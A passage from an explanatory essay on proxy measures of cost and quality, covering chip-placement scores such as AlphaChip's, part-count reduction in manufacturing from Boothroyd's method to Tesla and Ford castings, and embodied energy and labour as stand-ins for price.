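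Annealing scored best of all the methods on six of the nine test cases, and its final wires were shorter than those of the pre-trained AlphaChip on seven. But AlphaChip had the better total slack on five (six by the count in the paper's text), so the layout with shorter wires often had worse timing.

The results for one design, a four-core processor called BlackParrot, are especially awkward for the score:

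| Method | Score (lower is better) | Final wire length | Power | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 4,512 mW | −3,013 ns |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 4,569 mW | −1,487 ns |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 4,429 mW | −356 ns |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 4,470 mW | −322 ns |

The layout with the best score has the worst timing, while the layout with the worst score has the best timing. The human expert's score is poor mainly because of density and congestion. Yet on the large designs, the Cheng group found that the experts' layouts finished routing about as cleanly as AlphaChip's. Once the wires fit, reducing congestion further may bring little benefit, but it still improves a weighted-sum score. A limit on congestion would avoid this problem, but only if designers knew where to set it.

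To measure the problem more generally, Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of the Ariane core, all with fairly good scores, and compared their order by score with their order on each final measure. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. It converts easily into the chance that the better-scoring of two layouts really is better:

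| Final measure | Rank correlation with the score | Chance that the better-scoring layout is better |
|---|---|---|
| Wire length | 0.40 | 70% |
| Power | 0.32 | 66% |
| Total negative slack | 0.09 | 55% |
| Cell area | 0.06 | 53% |
| Worst negative slack | 0.05 | 53% |

For timing, choosing by score is barely better than choosing at random. Cheng and colleagues conclude that targeting the score isn't a sound way to design chips.

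Goldie and colleagues had already responded to a similar table in the group's first assessment. They pointed out that most of the correlations were weak but positive, that their method treats area as a fixed limit and doesn't try to reduce it, and that the sample included only layouts with good scores from a single older design. The last objection has some force, since leaving out the bad layouts usually lowers a correlation, and the new study still uses one design and a cut-off. But an optimizer ends its search among good layouts, where the score is little guide to which will be fastest. Like the mass-based estimates of rocket parts, the score can separate very different candidates but is little help with close ones.

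They also argued that machine learning often works with weak proxies. Language models, for example, learn by guessing the next word, which is a noisy signal. That comparison seems less convincing because random noise tends to average out over a large amount of text, but a longer search won't correct a layout score that leaves out something systematic, such as which paths are slow.

Google has its own evidence that the layouts are good. Goldie and colleagues report a blind study from 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 blocks by their final quality. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Google also used dozens of AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its AI chips. Outsiders can't check the comparison, because the blocks are confidential and the software licences forbid publishing such results. The comparison also doesn't show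 that the score was accurate, because engineers who choose among finished layouts by their final measurements can get good chips from a program with a mediocre objective, as long as it offers enough candidates.

Cheng and colleagues also counted the cost of the search, which at the cloud prices they give would be about $2,100 for fine-tuning AlphaChip on BlackParrot and about $36 for annealing.

### Learned scores and language-model agents

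Researchers still use wire length. *DiversePlace* (November 2026) says that learning-based placers commonly optimize the half-perimeter estimate because final wire length and the industry's final checks take too much computation to use during training. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) describes an earlier program, MaskRegulate, that also rewards regular arrangements of macros to try to improve the final PPA.

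*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) argues for learning the score from layouts by human experts. It lists several factors besides wire length that affect placement quality, including how easily the wires can be routed, the empty margin around each macro and power delivery. Experts take these into account even if they can't write down a formula. A learned score could include them, but it would also reflect the experts' habits, including any that don't suit a new manufacturing process.

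A different approach is to run the real tools less often and choose each run more carefully. *ORFS-agent* (2025) uses a language model to adjust the settings of OpenROAD's design flow. The model reads the wire length, timing and power from each run, then proposes new settings to improve the results after routing. According to the paper, it can do better than Bayesian optimization, a standard statistical search method, with fewer runs. The agent in *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) works through the design stages in order. When small adjustments stop helping, it suggests several larger changes, such as placing the macros again. It tries each change separately on the same saved version of the design and records the measurements.

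These agents depend on the measurements. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation*, a review from December 2025, concludes that language models can't reliably predict how a change to a circuit's description will affect power, performance and area without feedback from design tools. Even with that feedback, the models have trouble weighing one quantity against another, for instance when splitting a calculation into more steps makes a chip faster but larger.

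This work has started to report dollar figures, but for the cost of the search. *ARES* (Cuyckens, Jivanescu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that rewrites circuits to improve a combined PPA score, and reports the dollars spent on each call to the language model alongside that score. Starting from a multiply-accumulate unit (a basic building block of AI chips) drafted by a language model, the agent closed on average 91% of the gap to a version that engineers had optimized by hand. Tracking the spending also helped the researchers find savings. An elaborate memory of earlier designs, which previous work had credited with much of the improvement, gave no dependable gain over simply pasting the same experience together.

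## When does counting parts work as a measure of manufacturing cost?

Part count is a good guide to manufacturing cost when the designs being compared use similar parts and processes and have similar planned production volumes. Designers can find unnecessary parts without knowing any prices, and removing those parts usually saves money. Merging parts into one large, complicated piece is riskier, because that piece can need expensive tooling and be harder to make without flaws. Carmakers are now trying this with aluminium castings that replace dozens of smaller parts.

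### What each part adds

Someone has to draw every part in a product, buy or make it, inspect it, store it, pick it up and fasten it in place. Course notes from HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, list the savings from removing a part: a manual assembly line needs fewer workers, and an automated line needs one less station, with its feeder and fixtures. Small errors in size also have fewer chances to add up. If ten parts in a row are each 0.1 mm too long, the far end of the last one is 1 mm out of place.

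A new kind of part costs money before anyone assembles it. The US military's Defense Standardization Program estimated that adding one to the inventory costs $20,000, including design, testing, purchasing and logistics. That adds $20 to the cost of each machine if 1,000 are made, but only 2 cents if a million are made.

This cost depends on the number of different parts. A fifth identical screw adds almost nothing to it, but takes as long to tighten as the first. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Boothroyd & Dewhurst complexity factor* describes a measure that combines the numbers of parts, part types and places where parts meet. The resulting figure is useful mainly for comparing alternatives.

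### Which parts have to be separate?

The measure's namesakes, Boothroyd and Dewhurst of the University of Rhode Island, developed a widely used method for reducing part count. Boothroyd, in *Design for Assembly*, gives three questions to ask about each part as it joins the assembly:

1. Does it move relative to all the parts already in place when the product operates?
2. Does it have to be a different material from them, for fundamental reasons?
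3. Does it have to be separate so that someone can assemble or remove other parts?

If all three answers are no, the part is a candidate for removal. Most screws are. The number of parts that remain is the theoretical minimum, *N*. To see how far a design is from the ideal, engineers calculate its assembly efficiency:

$$E = \frac{3N}{t}$$

Here *t* is the predicted assembly time in seconds, and 3 seconds is the usual allowance for a part that is easy to pick up and insert. A product with four necessary parts that takes 120 seconds to assemble has an efficiency of 12/120, or 10%. Removing enough screws to reduce the time to 40 seconds raises the efficiency to 30%. Whitney's MIT course notes (2004) give a range from 5% for clumsy designs to 30% for good ones.

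The formula leaves out the cost of making the parts, and its inputs depend partly on judgement. *Evaluation and Comparison of Two Design for Assembly Methods* (Owensby, Shanthakumar and colleagues, 2011) used Boothroyd and Dewhurst's software to analyse a food chopper, a cordless drill and a can opener. The software required answers to 49 questions per part. The researchers considered 16 of these subjective, including three of the seven used to decide whether a part is necessary. For example, a designer with small fingers had little trouble inserting a part that one with larger fingers found difficult.

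Owensby and colleagues also tried a method that uses only the connections between parts. It required answering five questions per part, none of them subjective, but predicted assembly times 13–50% shorter than the software's. They assumed that the software's times were close to the truth, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is more accurate.

### Two redesigns and a break-even point

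Boothroyd's first example is a small assembly with a spindle, three sheet-metal parts and 20 fasteners. It costs $2.22, including 98 cents for assembly. A single, more complicated sheet-metal part and a spindle that snaps into it do the same job for about $1.00.

A less ambitious redesign keeps the three sheet-metal parts but uses only four screws, for a total of eight parts. These eight parts cost more than the original 24, because drilling and threading holes in the base costs more than the discarded fasteners did. The product is still cheaper overall because assembly takes much less time.

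In the second example, 36 fasteners hold together several machined parts, and assembly accounts for only $2.98 of the $128.33 total. None of the main parts moves, and they can all be the same metal, so applying the three questions leads to a single casting that would cost $51.87. Almost all of the saving comes from cheaper material and much less machining, so a method designed to reduce assembly costs can be worth using even when those costs are small.

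These are estimates from Boothroyd's research programme, not factory accounts, and his company sold the method. They also depend on volume. The casting's price includes $3,000 of tooling spread over 1,000 units. If the other costs per unit stay the same, the comparison changes as follows:

| Units made | Bolted assembly | Single casting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $128.33 | $348.87 |
| 38 | $128.33 | $127.82 |
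| 1,000 | $128.33 | $51.87 |

The casting is cheaper only in runs of 38 units or more, though the break-even point may be lower because the bolted version would probably also cost more per unit in very small batches. An optimizer that minimized part count would choose the casting even for a single unit.

Boothroyd warns that once the sheet-metal product was in production, redesigning it just to reduce assembly costs would almost certainly not be worthwhile, because the company would have to buy new tooling. That seems too cautious at the 200,000 units a year he assumes. The two-part design saves about 90 cents of assembly per unit. If the new tooling also cost the $30,000 he gives for the original, it would pay for itself in about two months. At 5,000 units a year, it would take more than six years.

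### Parts, connections and failures

Engineers also use part counts to predict how often a product will fail. If the failure of any part stops the product, and parts fail independently at steady rates, the rates add up:

$$\lambda = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_n$$

The mean time between failures is 1/*λ*, where *λ* is the product's failure rate. A product with 100 parts that each fail once in a million hours will fail about every 10,000 hours. With 50 such parts, it will fail about every 20,000 hours.

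The sum leaves out failures caused by mistakes in the design as a whole or in how people operate it. Jones, in *The System Complexity Metric (SCM) Explains Systems Design*, compares predictions with flight records for the International Space Station's life support. For four machines together, the prediction was a failure every 1,780 hours, but in flight they failed about every 384. (Jones says that failure rates were about ten times higher than predicted. That is true of the urine processor, but for the four machines together his figures give a factor of 4.6.)

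Jones measures complexity by counting connections as well as components:

$$\mathrm{SCM} = N + I$$

A system can be scored by adding *N*, the number of major components in its block diagram, to *I*, the number of one-way interactions between them. Life support on a spacecraft, for example, can be divided into five subsystems, for air, water, food, waste and fire. If the spacecraft recycles its air and water, there are 11 interactions between the subsystems, such as the air system passing moisture to the water system, so the score is 16. If the crew brings all its supplies from Earth, there are only three interactions, and the score is 8. Counting subsystems alone would rate the two designs equal.

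Jones reports that this score accounts for 93% of the variation in cost across the station's life support machines and some simple storage equipment. This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the costs are estimates from the Advanced Missions Cost Model, which relies largely on mass. The result therefore mainly shows that complexity tracks mass, another proxy. The data also include the five recycling machines twice, once individually and once as a combined total. Without the total, the score accounts for about 61% of the variation. Among the five machines alone, it accounts for about 29%.

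| Equipment | Complexity score | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 3 | $6.3 million |
| Urine processor | 19 | $126 million |
| Carbon dioxide reduction system | 31 | $13.8 million |
| Oxygen generator | 33 | $116 million |
| Carbon dioxide removal system | 33 | $170 million |
| Water processor | 41 | $300 million |

The two carbon dioxide systems have nearly the same score, but one costs 12 times as much as the other. The measure can distinguish a water recycler from a tank, but it is a poor way to choose between two recyclers. Jones says that only large differences in score mean much.

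### A fuel nozzle in one piece

The best-known success of merging parts is the fuel nozzle tip in the LEAP jet engine, which GE Aviation developed with the French company Safran. A single 3D-printed piece replaced 20 pieces welded together, according to *Transformation In 3D* (Kover, 2018), an article on GE's own website. GE says the new tip is 25% lighter, five times as durable and 30% more cost-efficient, but the article doesn't explain how GE calculated the cost figure.

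Engineers tried and failed eight times to cast the tip before turning to printing. So whether one piece was cheaper than 20 depended on the manufacturing process. Mohammad Ehteshami, then GE Aviation's head of engineering, says in another GE article that complexity "used to be expensive" in jet engines and that printing changed this.

Printing brought its own costs. GE built a plant with more than 40 printers and assembled a team of about 100 people to work out how to make the tips in volume. Engineers also have to calibrate every new printer for the material. The plant had printed more than 33,000 tips by November 2018, and orders for the engine exceeded 16,000. GE could therefore spread these costs over many tips, whereas a company that needed only 50 nozzles might have been better off welding them.

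### Tesla's castings after a crash

Large car castings are more controversial. The rear floor of Tesla's Model Y is a single aluminium casting that replaces around 70 components, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham reveals key findings from Tesla mega casting study*. S&P Global reports worries in the industry about the investment such castings require, the waste when one is defective, and the cost of repairs after a crash.

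Replacing many small parts with one large casting can waste more, because a single flaw can ruin the whole piece, as it can with a large chip. If each of 70 small parts has a 0.1% chance of a serious flaw, the factory throws away about one part in a thousand. If a single casting has the same chance of a flaw in each of 70 places, about 7% of the castings will be bad. Melting them down recovers the metal but not the machine time.

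Repair costs have been less of a problem than critics expected. The German trade magazine Autoservicepraxis (2024) reported fears that giant castings would make cars disposable, because repairs after a rear-end collision might cost more than the car was worth. Responding to predictions in 2023 that such castings would raise insurance premiums, Thatcham Research, a British institute that studies crash repairs, spent two years crash-testing Model Ys and trying out repairs. It found that a large casting can be cheaper to repair than a traditional steel structure if the manufacturer designs it with repairs in mind (Euroguss, 2025).

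Insurance claims are consistent with this. The Allianz Center for Technology (2025), part of the German insurer Allianz, looked at third-party claims in which the other car was a Model Y. Only 1.3% involved damage to the casting, and none required replacing all of it. The centre expects repair costs to be low only if the casting does not extend into the car's outer areas and workshops have suitable repair methods and training.

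The repairs are affordable largely because Tesla made part of the casting replaceable. In Tesla's earlier, two-piece version, workshops could replace the rear rail as a unit, according to Allianz Zentrum für Technik's *AZT Technische Mitteilung* (2024). In the one-piece version the rail is part of the casting, so a workshop has to cut off the damaged end at a defined point and fit a new section. Richard Billyeald, Thatcham's research chief, says in WardsAuto's *Mega Cast Construction Saves on Vehicle Repairs, Study Finds* that being able to replace the vulnerable sections matters most.

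Boothroyd's three questions don't cover how often a part gets damaged. A rail is a candidate for merging with its neighbours if it never moves relative to them, could be made of the same metal and doesn't block access to them, even if drivers often damage it.

Tesla also planned to cast the entire underbody of a new small car in one piece. The Reuters story *Tesla retreats from next-generation gigacasting manufacturing process* (Shirouzu and Piovaccari, 2024) cites two unnamed sources who said the company had backed away from the plan. Work reportedly stopped in autumn 2023, and one source said suppliers were adapting Tesla's existing three-piece process instead. The story links the decision to falling sales and stronger competition, so it isn't evidence that Tesla regretted its existing castings. But going from three pieces to one apparently wasn't worth the expense and difficulty at the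 time.

### Ford's two castings

Other manufacturers have continued to adopt large castings. Volvo presented one for the rear of its EX60 in January 2026 (All About Industries). Ford has made part reduction a selling point of the Fathom, an electric pickup due in 2027. Ford says two castings in each truck replace 146 parts (Lambert, *Ford casts 5,000 'unicastings' for Fathom EV truck in Tesla-style shift*, 2026). The comparison is with the body structure of the Ford Maverick (TFLcar, *Ford Gives More Detail on Its New $30K Midsize Truck*, 2026).

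The reduction looks much smaller across the whole vehicle. Ford's figures, quoted in EVKX's *Ford Fathom*, are 20% fewer parts and 25% fewer fasteners. The work on each remaining part can also increase. Ford trims and machines every casting, then X-rays it for hidden holes, measures it in a climate-controlled room and scans its surface. Technicians also test samples for strength and chemical composition. Ford made more than 5,000 castings while refining the process, before it sold any of the trucks.

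Ford is also spending $2 billion to convert its Louisville plant, according to Work Truck. Only part of that is for the castings, since the factory previously built petrol vehicles. The conversion would cost $2,000 per truck if spread over a million trucks, or $10,000 per truck over 200,000. Ford has announced a starting price of $28,350, but we can't tell from that what the truck costs to make. Evidence from full production won't be available until 2027 at the earliest.

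Electronics raise the same problem of comparing unlike parts. The Drive's *The $30,000 Ford Electric Truck Might Be the Affordable Rivian* (2026) counts 70 electronic control modules in Ford's F-150 Lightning, seven in the current Rivian pickup and five main ones in Ford's new truck. Each of those five does the work of several older modules, so having a fourteenth as many modules as the Lightning won't make the new truck's electronics a fourteenth of the cost. Similarly, Dean notes that a composite structure may cost more than an aluminium one even if it has fewer parts.

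Ford's engineers have the motto "The best part is no part", but they also put dollar values on design changes. According to Jalopnik's *How Ford's Bounty Hunters And F1 Engineers Are Improving Efficiency*, they calculated that raising the truck's roof by 1 mm would add $1.30 to the cost of the battery or reduce the range by 0.055 miles. This let the aerodynamics and headroom teams compare their demands. Part count couldn't have helped them, because raising the roof doesn't change the number of parts.

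## Can embodied energy stand in for price?

Embodied energy is all the energy used to make a product, including the energy its suppliers used. Every part and manufacturing step uses energy, so designers can use joules to compare things that they can't compare by part count, such as a casting and a circuit board. Across whole industries, embodied energy follows dollar output quite closely if analysts also count the energy behind wages and taxes. But much of that agreement comes from how the accounts are calculated, and it does little to help a designer choose between two products.

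### Adding up the supply chain

A car factory's direct energy is the gas it burns and the electricity it draws. The factory also buys steel from a company that burned coal to make it, and that company bought machines that contain steel. An analyst who follows this chain by hand has to stop somewhere. *The energy cost of goods and services* (Bullard and Herendeen, 1975) develops a method that covers the whole chain at once, using government tables of what each industry buys from the others.

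Let *aᵢⱼ* be the dollars of sector *i*'s output that sector *j* buys to make one dollar of its own, and let *eⱼ* be sector *j*'s direct energy per dollar. Its total energy per dollar, *εⱼ*, is its direct energy plus the total energy in everything it buys:

$$\varepsilon_j = e_j + \sum_i \varepsilon_i\,a_{ij}$$

There is one such equation for each sector. In matrix form they are *ε* = *e* + *εA*, which gives

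$$\varepsilon = e\,(I - A)^{-1}$$

*I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse equals *I* + *A* + *A*² + …, where each term after the first goes one step further back along the supply chain.

Take an economy with two sectors, metals and machinery:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.2 \\ 0.3 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad e = (5,\ 1)$$

The first column means that a dollar of metal takes 10 cents of metal and 30 cents of machinery. The second column means that a dollar of machinery takes 20 cents of metal and 10 cents of machinery. Metals use 5 megajoules of direct energy per dollar and machinery uses 1. The inverse is

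$$(I - A)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.267 \\ 0.4 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the total for metals is 5 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 6.4 megajoules per dollar, and the total for machinery is 5 × 0.267 + 1 × 1.2 = 2.53. Of machinery's 2.53 megajoules, its own factories use 1, its immediate suppliers use 1.1, and companies further back use the rest. Metals need five times as much direct energy as machinery, but only about 2.5 times as much in total.

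### Prices inside the joules

The table *A* is in dollars because statisticians compile it largely from what companies pay each other. To estimate the embodied energy of a $100 machine, an analyst multiplies its price by 2.53 and gets 253 megajoules. If the maker raises the price to $120 because orders are strong, the estimate rises to 304 megajoules, although the machine hasn't changed. Two machines from the same sector always rank the same by estimated embodied energy as by price, so an optimizer that used these figures to choose between them would pick the cheaper one.

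Analysts can avoid some of this by measuring energy use at each factory, a method called process analysis. It works well for the last few steps of production but misses the many small contributions from suppliers further up the chain. *Net Energy Analysis*, by Bullard, Penner and Pilati, describes how to combine the two methods. Analysts collect factory data only where it improves the answer enough to justify the expense, and still take the rest from the dollar tables.

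Some early users of these methods considered them more stable than money. Rombough and Koen, who studied nuclear power plants, claimed that the results of an energy analysis are "generally independent of time, economic instability and even the supply of energy." A reply, *Comments on "Total Energy Investment in Nuclear Power Plants"*, called this a basic misconception and pointed out that technology changes. Energy estimates can also inherit errors from the cost estimates they are based on. Tyner (1985), in *Net Energy Analysis of Nuclear and Wind Power Systems*, complains that other analysts had based their energy estimates for nuclear power on preliminary engineering costs, which turned out to be seriously wrong even after allowing for inflation.

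### Eighty-seven sectors

If embodied energy were proportional to price, every sector of the economy would have the same embodied energy per dollar of output. Robert Costanza tested this with an 87-sector model of the US economy and published the results in *Science* in 1980. In a later account, *Toward a sustainable and desirable future*, he wrote that embodied energy accounted for 85–98% of the variation in the sectors' dollar output once he included sunlight and the energy embodied in labour and government. Without them, he found almost no correlation.

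Herendeen challenged this result, and he and Costanza then worked on it together. In *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy*, Costanza and Herendeen (1984) counted fossil fuels, hydropower and nuclear power, but not sunlight, for 1963, 1967 and 1972. They kept Costanza's treatment of labour and government. Government is a sector that sells its services in return for taxes. Standard tables treat households as final customers outside the production system, but here they are a sector that buys food, heating and cars and sells labour. The energy in an hour of work therefore includes the energy used to feed, house and transport the worker.

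With all 87 sectors, embodied energy accounted for about 98% of the variation in dollar output. Households and government are so large that they dominate such a comparison, and without them the figure was 85–87%. That is still a strong correlation, but energy per dollar varied a lot between industries. These are some of the 1967 figures, converted to megajoules per 1972 dollar:

| Sector | Embodied energy per dollar |
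|---|---|
| Crude oil and gas | 38 MJ |
| Office and computing machines | 94 MJ |
| Food | 100 MJ |
| Iron and steel | 245 MJ |
| Chemicals | 366 MJ |
| Paving | 559 MJ |

A dollar's worth of chemicals embodied almost four times as much energy as a dollar's worth of food. A designer who priced both at the same rate per joule would avoid chemicals far more than their market price justified.

Crude oil has a low figure because Costanza and Herendeen assigned the energy in a fuel to whoever burned it, which treats the fuel industries only as a delivery service. When they instead assigned the energy to the industries that first extract or generate it, a dollar of coal embodied 52 times as much energy. For 1967, again excluding households and government, the share of variation explained fell from 87% to 25%. Fuels are the cheapest way to buy energy, so counting the energy in them as part of the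 product weakens the correlation with price.

### Why counting wages helps so much

The effect of adding labour is easier to see with the two-sector economy. Value added is what remains of a dollar of sales after a company has paid its suppliers, and it covers wages, taxes and profits. It is 60 cents for metals and 70 cents for machinery. Suppose that wages are 60% of value added in both sectors, and that households spend 30% of their income on metals and 70% on machinery. (That is an odd way to live, but it avoids a third industry.)

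Solving the equations again gives 11.94 megajoules per dollar for metals and 8.07 for machinery. Both figures have risen by 5.54, so metals now have 1.5 times as much embodied energy per dollar as machinery, down from 2.5 times.

The increases are equal because, traced back far enough, the price of any product consists entirely of value added. If wages are always 60% of value added, then every dollar of output contains 60 cents of wages somewhere in its supply chain. In symbols, value added per dollar is *v* = **1**(*I* − *A*), where **1** is a row of ones, so

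$$0.6\,v\,(I - A)^{-1} = 0.6\cdot\mathbf{1}$$

Adding households therefore adds the same energy to each dollar of every product. This brings the sectors proportionally closer together whatever their energy use.

Critics had suspected something similar. They argued that adding a large wage bill to every sector must push the energy figures together, so that the correlation was a mathematical artifact. Costanza and Herendeen tested this by replacing the actual wages of 1967 with invented ones. The last column of the table is the standard deviation of energy per dollar divided by its mean:

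| Wages assigned to each sector | Variation in output explained | Relative spread of energy per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 1.02 |
| Actual wages | 87% | 0.64 |
| A fixed share of value added | 83% | 0.65 |
| A fixed share of all inputs | 46% | 0.97 |
| Mirror image of actual wages | 1% | 1.22 |

In the mirror-image case, Costanza and Herendeen replaced above-average wages with wages equally far below the average, and the correlation disappeared. They concluded that the original correlation was real, because if adding any large wage bill could produce it, it would have appeared in this case too.

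That refutes the simplest version of the criticism. But setting wages at a fixed share of value added worked nearly as well as using actual wages, and in that case the improvement follows from arithmetic. Costanza and Herendeen say the result was to be expected, since actual wages are a large and fairly constant part of value added. So most of the improvement seems to reflect how American companies divided their income and to have little to do with energy.

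A better argument for a real connection starts from Herendeen's proof that all sectors have the same energy per dollar only if their direct energy use is proportional to the value added that remains outside the system. Once wages and taxes are counted inside the system, what remains is income from property, such as profits and rent. Costanza and Herendeen found that this income correlated fairly well with fuel use, perhaps because industries with a lot of machinery earn a return on it and also need fuel to run it.

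They also said that the relationship need not hold for individual transactions, just as the gas laws describe large numbers of molecules but not individual ones. An engineer's choice of a pump is an individual transaction, so the relationship may not hold for it.

### Huettner, Georgescu-Roegen and the replies

The economist D. A. Huettner, who raised the artifact argument, also objected to double counting. If a car's embodied energy includes the worker's dinner, and the dinner also counts as household consumption, the same fuel is counted twice. Costanza's answer is to include households in the system, so that dinner is an input to labour, just as steel is an input to cars. Only what leaves the system, such as new capital and net exports, then counts as final output, and the energy in that output equals the fuel that went in. This removes the double counting, but it treats people's consumption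 as an input to their work, when most people would call it the purpose of working.

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, the economist best known for bringing thermodynamics into economics, also rejected an energy theory of value. He argued that available energy is necessary for a thing to be useful but not sufficient, since a poisonous mushroom has it too. He also thought that materials were scarce in their own right. Metal that wears off a coin or a bearing scatters too widely for anyone to collect, so counting joules leaves out part of what production uses up.

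Costanza's case for energy is a partial reply. The Earth exchanges almost no matter with space but constantly receives sunlight, so energy is the only input the planet receives from outside. Land, labour and machines all take energy to produce or maintain. With enough energy, people could in principle recover scattered metal. But a manufacturer who needs copper this year has to compete for what the mines can deliver this year, and the price reflects that limited supply, however much energy the mining took.

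Costanza later took the more modest position that "energy cost" is a more accurate term than "energy value". He says costs and prices tend to converge in well-behaved markets, but not always. He also recalls that his former supervisor, the ecologist H. T. Odum, disliked the original result for the opposite reason to the economists. Odum thought money left out too much to correlate with embodied energy.

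Lavine and Butler (1982) found even higher correlations by counting sunlight. In *Use of Embodied Energy Values to Price Environmental Factors*, they reported that their measure might explain 92–99% of the variation in economic value across 87 sectors, and 95–99% of the variation in the US economy from 1929 to 1976. The 1929–1976 result is weak evidence, because any two quantities that grow for half a century will correlate.

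### Labour against electricity, oil and steel

If wages account for most of the result, labour alone should predict prices about as well as energy that includes labour. Cockshott and Cottrell (1994), in *Value's Law, Value's Metric*, tested labour against other inputs using British data for 1984. They were defending the labour theory of value, which says goods exchange in proportion to the working time needed to make them. For each of about 100 sectors, they calculated how much labour, electricity, oil, and iron and steel its output contained, directly and through suppliers. They then used each quantity to predict the sector's total sales.

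| Input | Variation in sales explained | Relative spread of content per pound of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 96% | 0.19 |
| Electricity | 68% | 0.70 |
| Oil | 64% | 2.16 |
| Iron and steel | 33% | 1.48 |

Adding electricity or steel to labour didn't improve the prediction, but adding oil did. Cockshott and Cottrell suggest this is because North Sea oil took less labour to extract than oil from the costliest wells elsewhere, yet sold at the world price. The owners of an unusually good oilfield collect the difference as rent, which neither working hours nor joules can explain. *Labour Time versus Alternative Value Bases* (Cockshott and Cottrell, 1997), a later article, again concluded that labour predicted prices better than any of the other inputs.

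These results are consistent with the American ones. Cockshott and Cottrell used standard tables, so their electricity figures leave out workers' home use. Energy predicts prices poorly in both countries when households are excluded, and well when they are included. Labour predicts prices well on its own.

But the labour figures are also based on money. The British tables recorded wages in pounds, and Cockshott and Cottrell converted them to hours by assuming that everyone earned £1 an hour. The fit hardly changed when they used average earnings for each industry instead. Both calculations still started from the wage bill. If wages are a steady share of value added, labour content per pound of sales will be steady, by the same arithmetic as before.

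Sabatino (2026), in *Humbug labor values*, makes a stronger version of this criticism. She argues that the method Anwar Shaikh introduced in 1984, which Cockshott and Cottrell followed, only rearranges identities in the national accounts. The method gave high correlations for a wide range of random data, including an input–output table whose entries spelled "HUMBUG".

### Large industries and small ones

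Another objection applies equally to labour and energy. Larger industries have higher sales and use more of everything, so their total sales can correlate strongly with their total use of labour or energy even if neither has anything to do with price.

Suppose four industries have sales of $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion and $1,000 billion, and use 4, 1, 1 and 4 megajoules per dollar of sales. Energy per dollar varies fourfold and is unrelated to an industry's size. Yet on a logarithmic scale, total energy explains 93% of the variation in total sales.

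Kliman (1999), in *New Evidence on Sectoral Prices and Values*, tried to remove this effect from US data for 1977–1997. He found the usual high correlation between total prices and total labour values, then divided both by each sector's costs, which leaves something like the markup over cost. After this adjustment, labour values explained an average of 0.3% of the variation in prices, and no more than 1% in any year. He also found that a sector's price was, on average, no closer to its own labour value than to those of other sectors. The published version, *The law of value and laws of statistics* (Kliman, 2002), concludes that labour values predict prices no better than other random variables would.

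Cockshott and Cottrell (2005), in *Robust correlations between prices and labour values*, replied that dividing by cost removes the signal and leaves the noise. They have a point, because a sector's costs make up most of its price and already reflect the labour of its suppliers. Kliman's test therefore tests only whether labour explains the profit margin. Cottrell had also argued in an earlier email debate that industries have no common size to correct for, since one sells bottles and another gallons. *Humbug Aggregate Price-Value Correlations* replied that if total prices and total values exist, analysts can still adjust them for scale.

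The spread of content per pound or dollar of sales avoids this dispute, because multiplying an industry's output by ten doesn't change it. By that measure, labour still does much better than electricity, oil or steel, and embodied energy looks weaker than its 98% correlation suggests. Even after Costanza and Herendeen included households and government in their model, the standard deviation of energy per dollar was about two-thirds of the mean.

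### What exergy corrects

A megajoule of electricity is more useful than a megajoule of warm water, because it can run a motor or melt steel as well as heat a bath, and warm water can do little besides fill the bath. Counting every joule equally, as we have so far, ignores this difference. Costanza and Herendeen partly allowed for it by converting each form of energy to the primary fuel used to produce it. In their 1972 figures, each unit of electricity counted as 3.77 units of fuel and each unit of refined petroleum as 1.15.

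Exergy is a more general correction. It measures the most work that a source of energy could do as it comes into balance with its surroundings. For an amount of heat *Q* at a steady temperature *T*, with surroundings at *T₀*, both in kelvins, it is

$$B = Q\left(1 - \frac{T_0}{T}\right)$$

In a room at 20°C, a megajoule of electricity has a full megajoule of exergy, a megajoule of heat at 1,000°C has 0.77, and a megajoule of heat at 60°C has only 0.12. Heating water with electricity therefore uses as much energy as heating it with waste heat from a nearby factory, but more exergy. An optimizer that minimized exergy use would select the waste heat, while one that minimized energy use would rank the two equally.

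Using exergy instead of energy is an improvement where a design mixes heat and electricity, and it requires no prices. But exergy measures only the ability to do work. A kilowatt-hour of electricity has the same exergy at three in the morning as on a winter evening when every power station is running, though its market price can be several times higher in the evening. A surgeon and a porter also need about the same amount of food for an hour's work, so exergy can't account for the higher price of the surgeon's hour. Adding the energy their households use would only measure how much each of them spends.

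### The bracket and a wall

In the 1970s some advocates of energy accounting wanted to use it to make decisions as well as explain prices. Darmstadter's *Energy accounting vs the market* gives the example of choosing between a bus system and a rapid-rail line mainly by their energy use. Such a comparison would leave out passengers' time, much as minimizing an airliner's climate effect produced a slow aircraft with high crew costs.

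For the metal arm in the first section, minimizing mass favours aluminium, but minimizing embodied energy favours steel if the aluminium is new. Making steel from ore takes roughly 25 megajoules per kilogram, and making new aluminium takes roughly 200. The 1.00 kg steel arm therefore embodies about 25 megajoules and the 0.49 kg aluminium arm about 98. If the aluminium comes from scrap, at perhaps 20 megajoules per kilogram, the aluminium arm embodies only about 10 megajoules and becomes the better choice. Milling adds little in either case, because a 5-kilowatt machine uses less than 2 megajoules in six minutes.

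Insulating a wall shows how large the penalty can be when a design uses energy throughout its life. Thicker insulation takes more energy to make but saves heat. For one square metre of wall with insulation *x* metres thick, total energy and total cost are

$$E = ux + \frac{K}{x}, \qquad C = cx + \frac{pK}{x}$$

Here *u* and *c* are the embodied energy and installed cost of a cubic metre of insulation, *K*/*x* is the heat lost over the life of the building, and *p* is the price of heat. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the best thicknesses:

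$$x_E = \sqrt{\frac{K}{u}}, \qquad x_C = \sqrt{\frac{pK}{c}}$$

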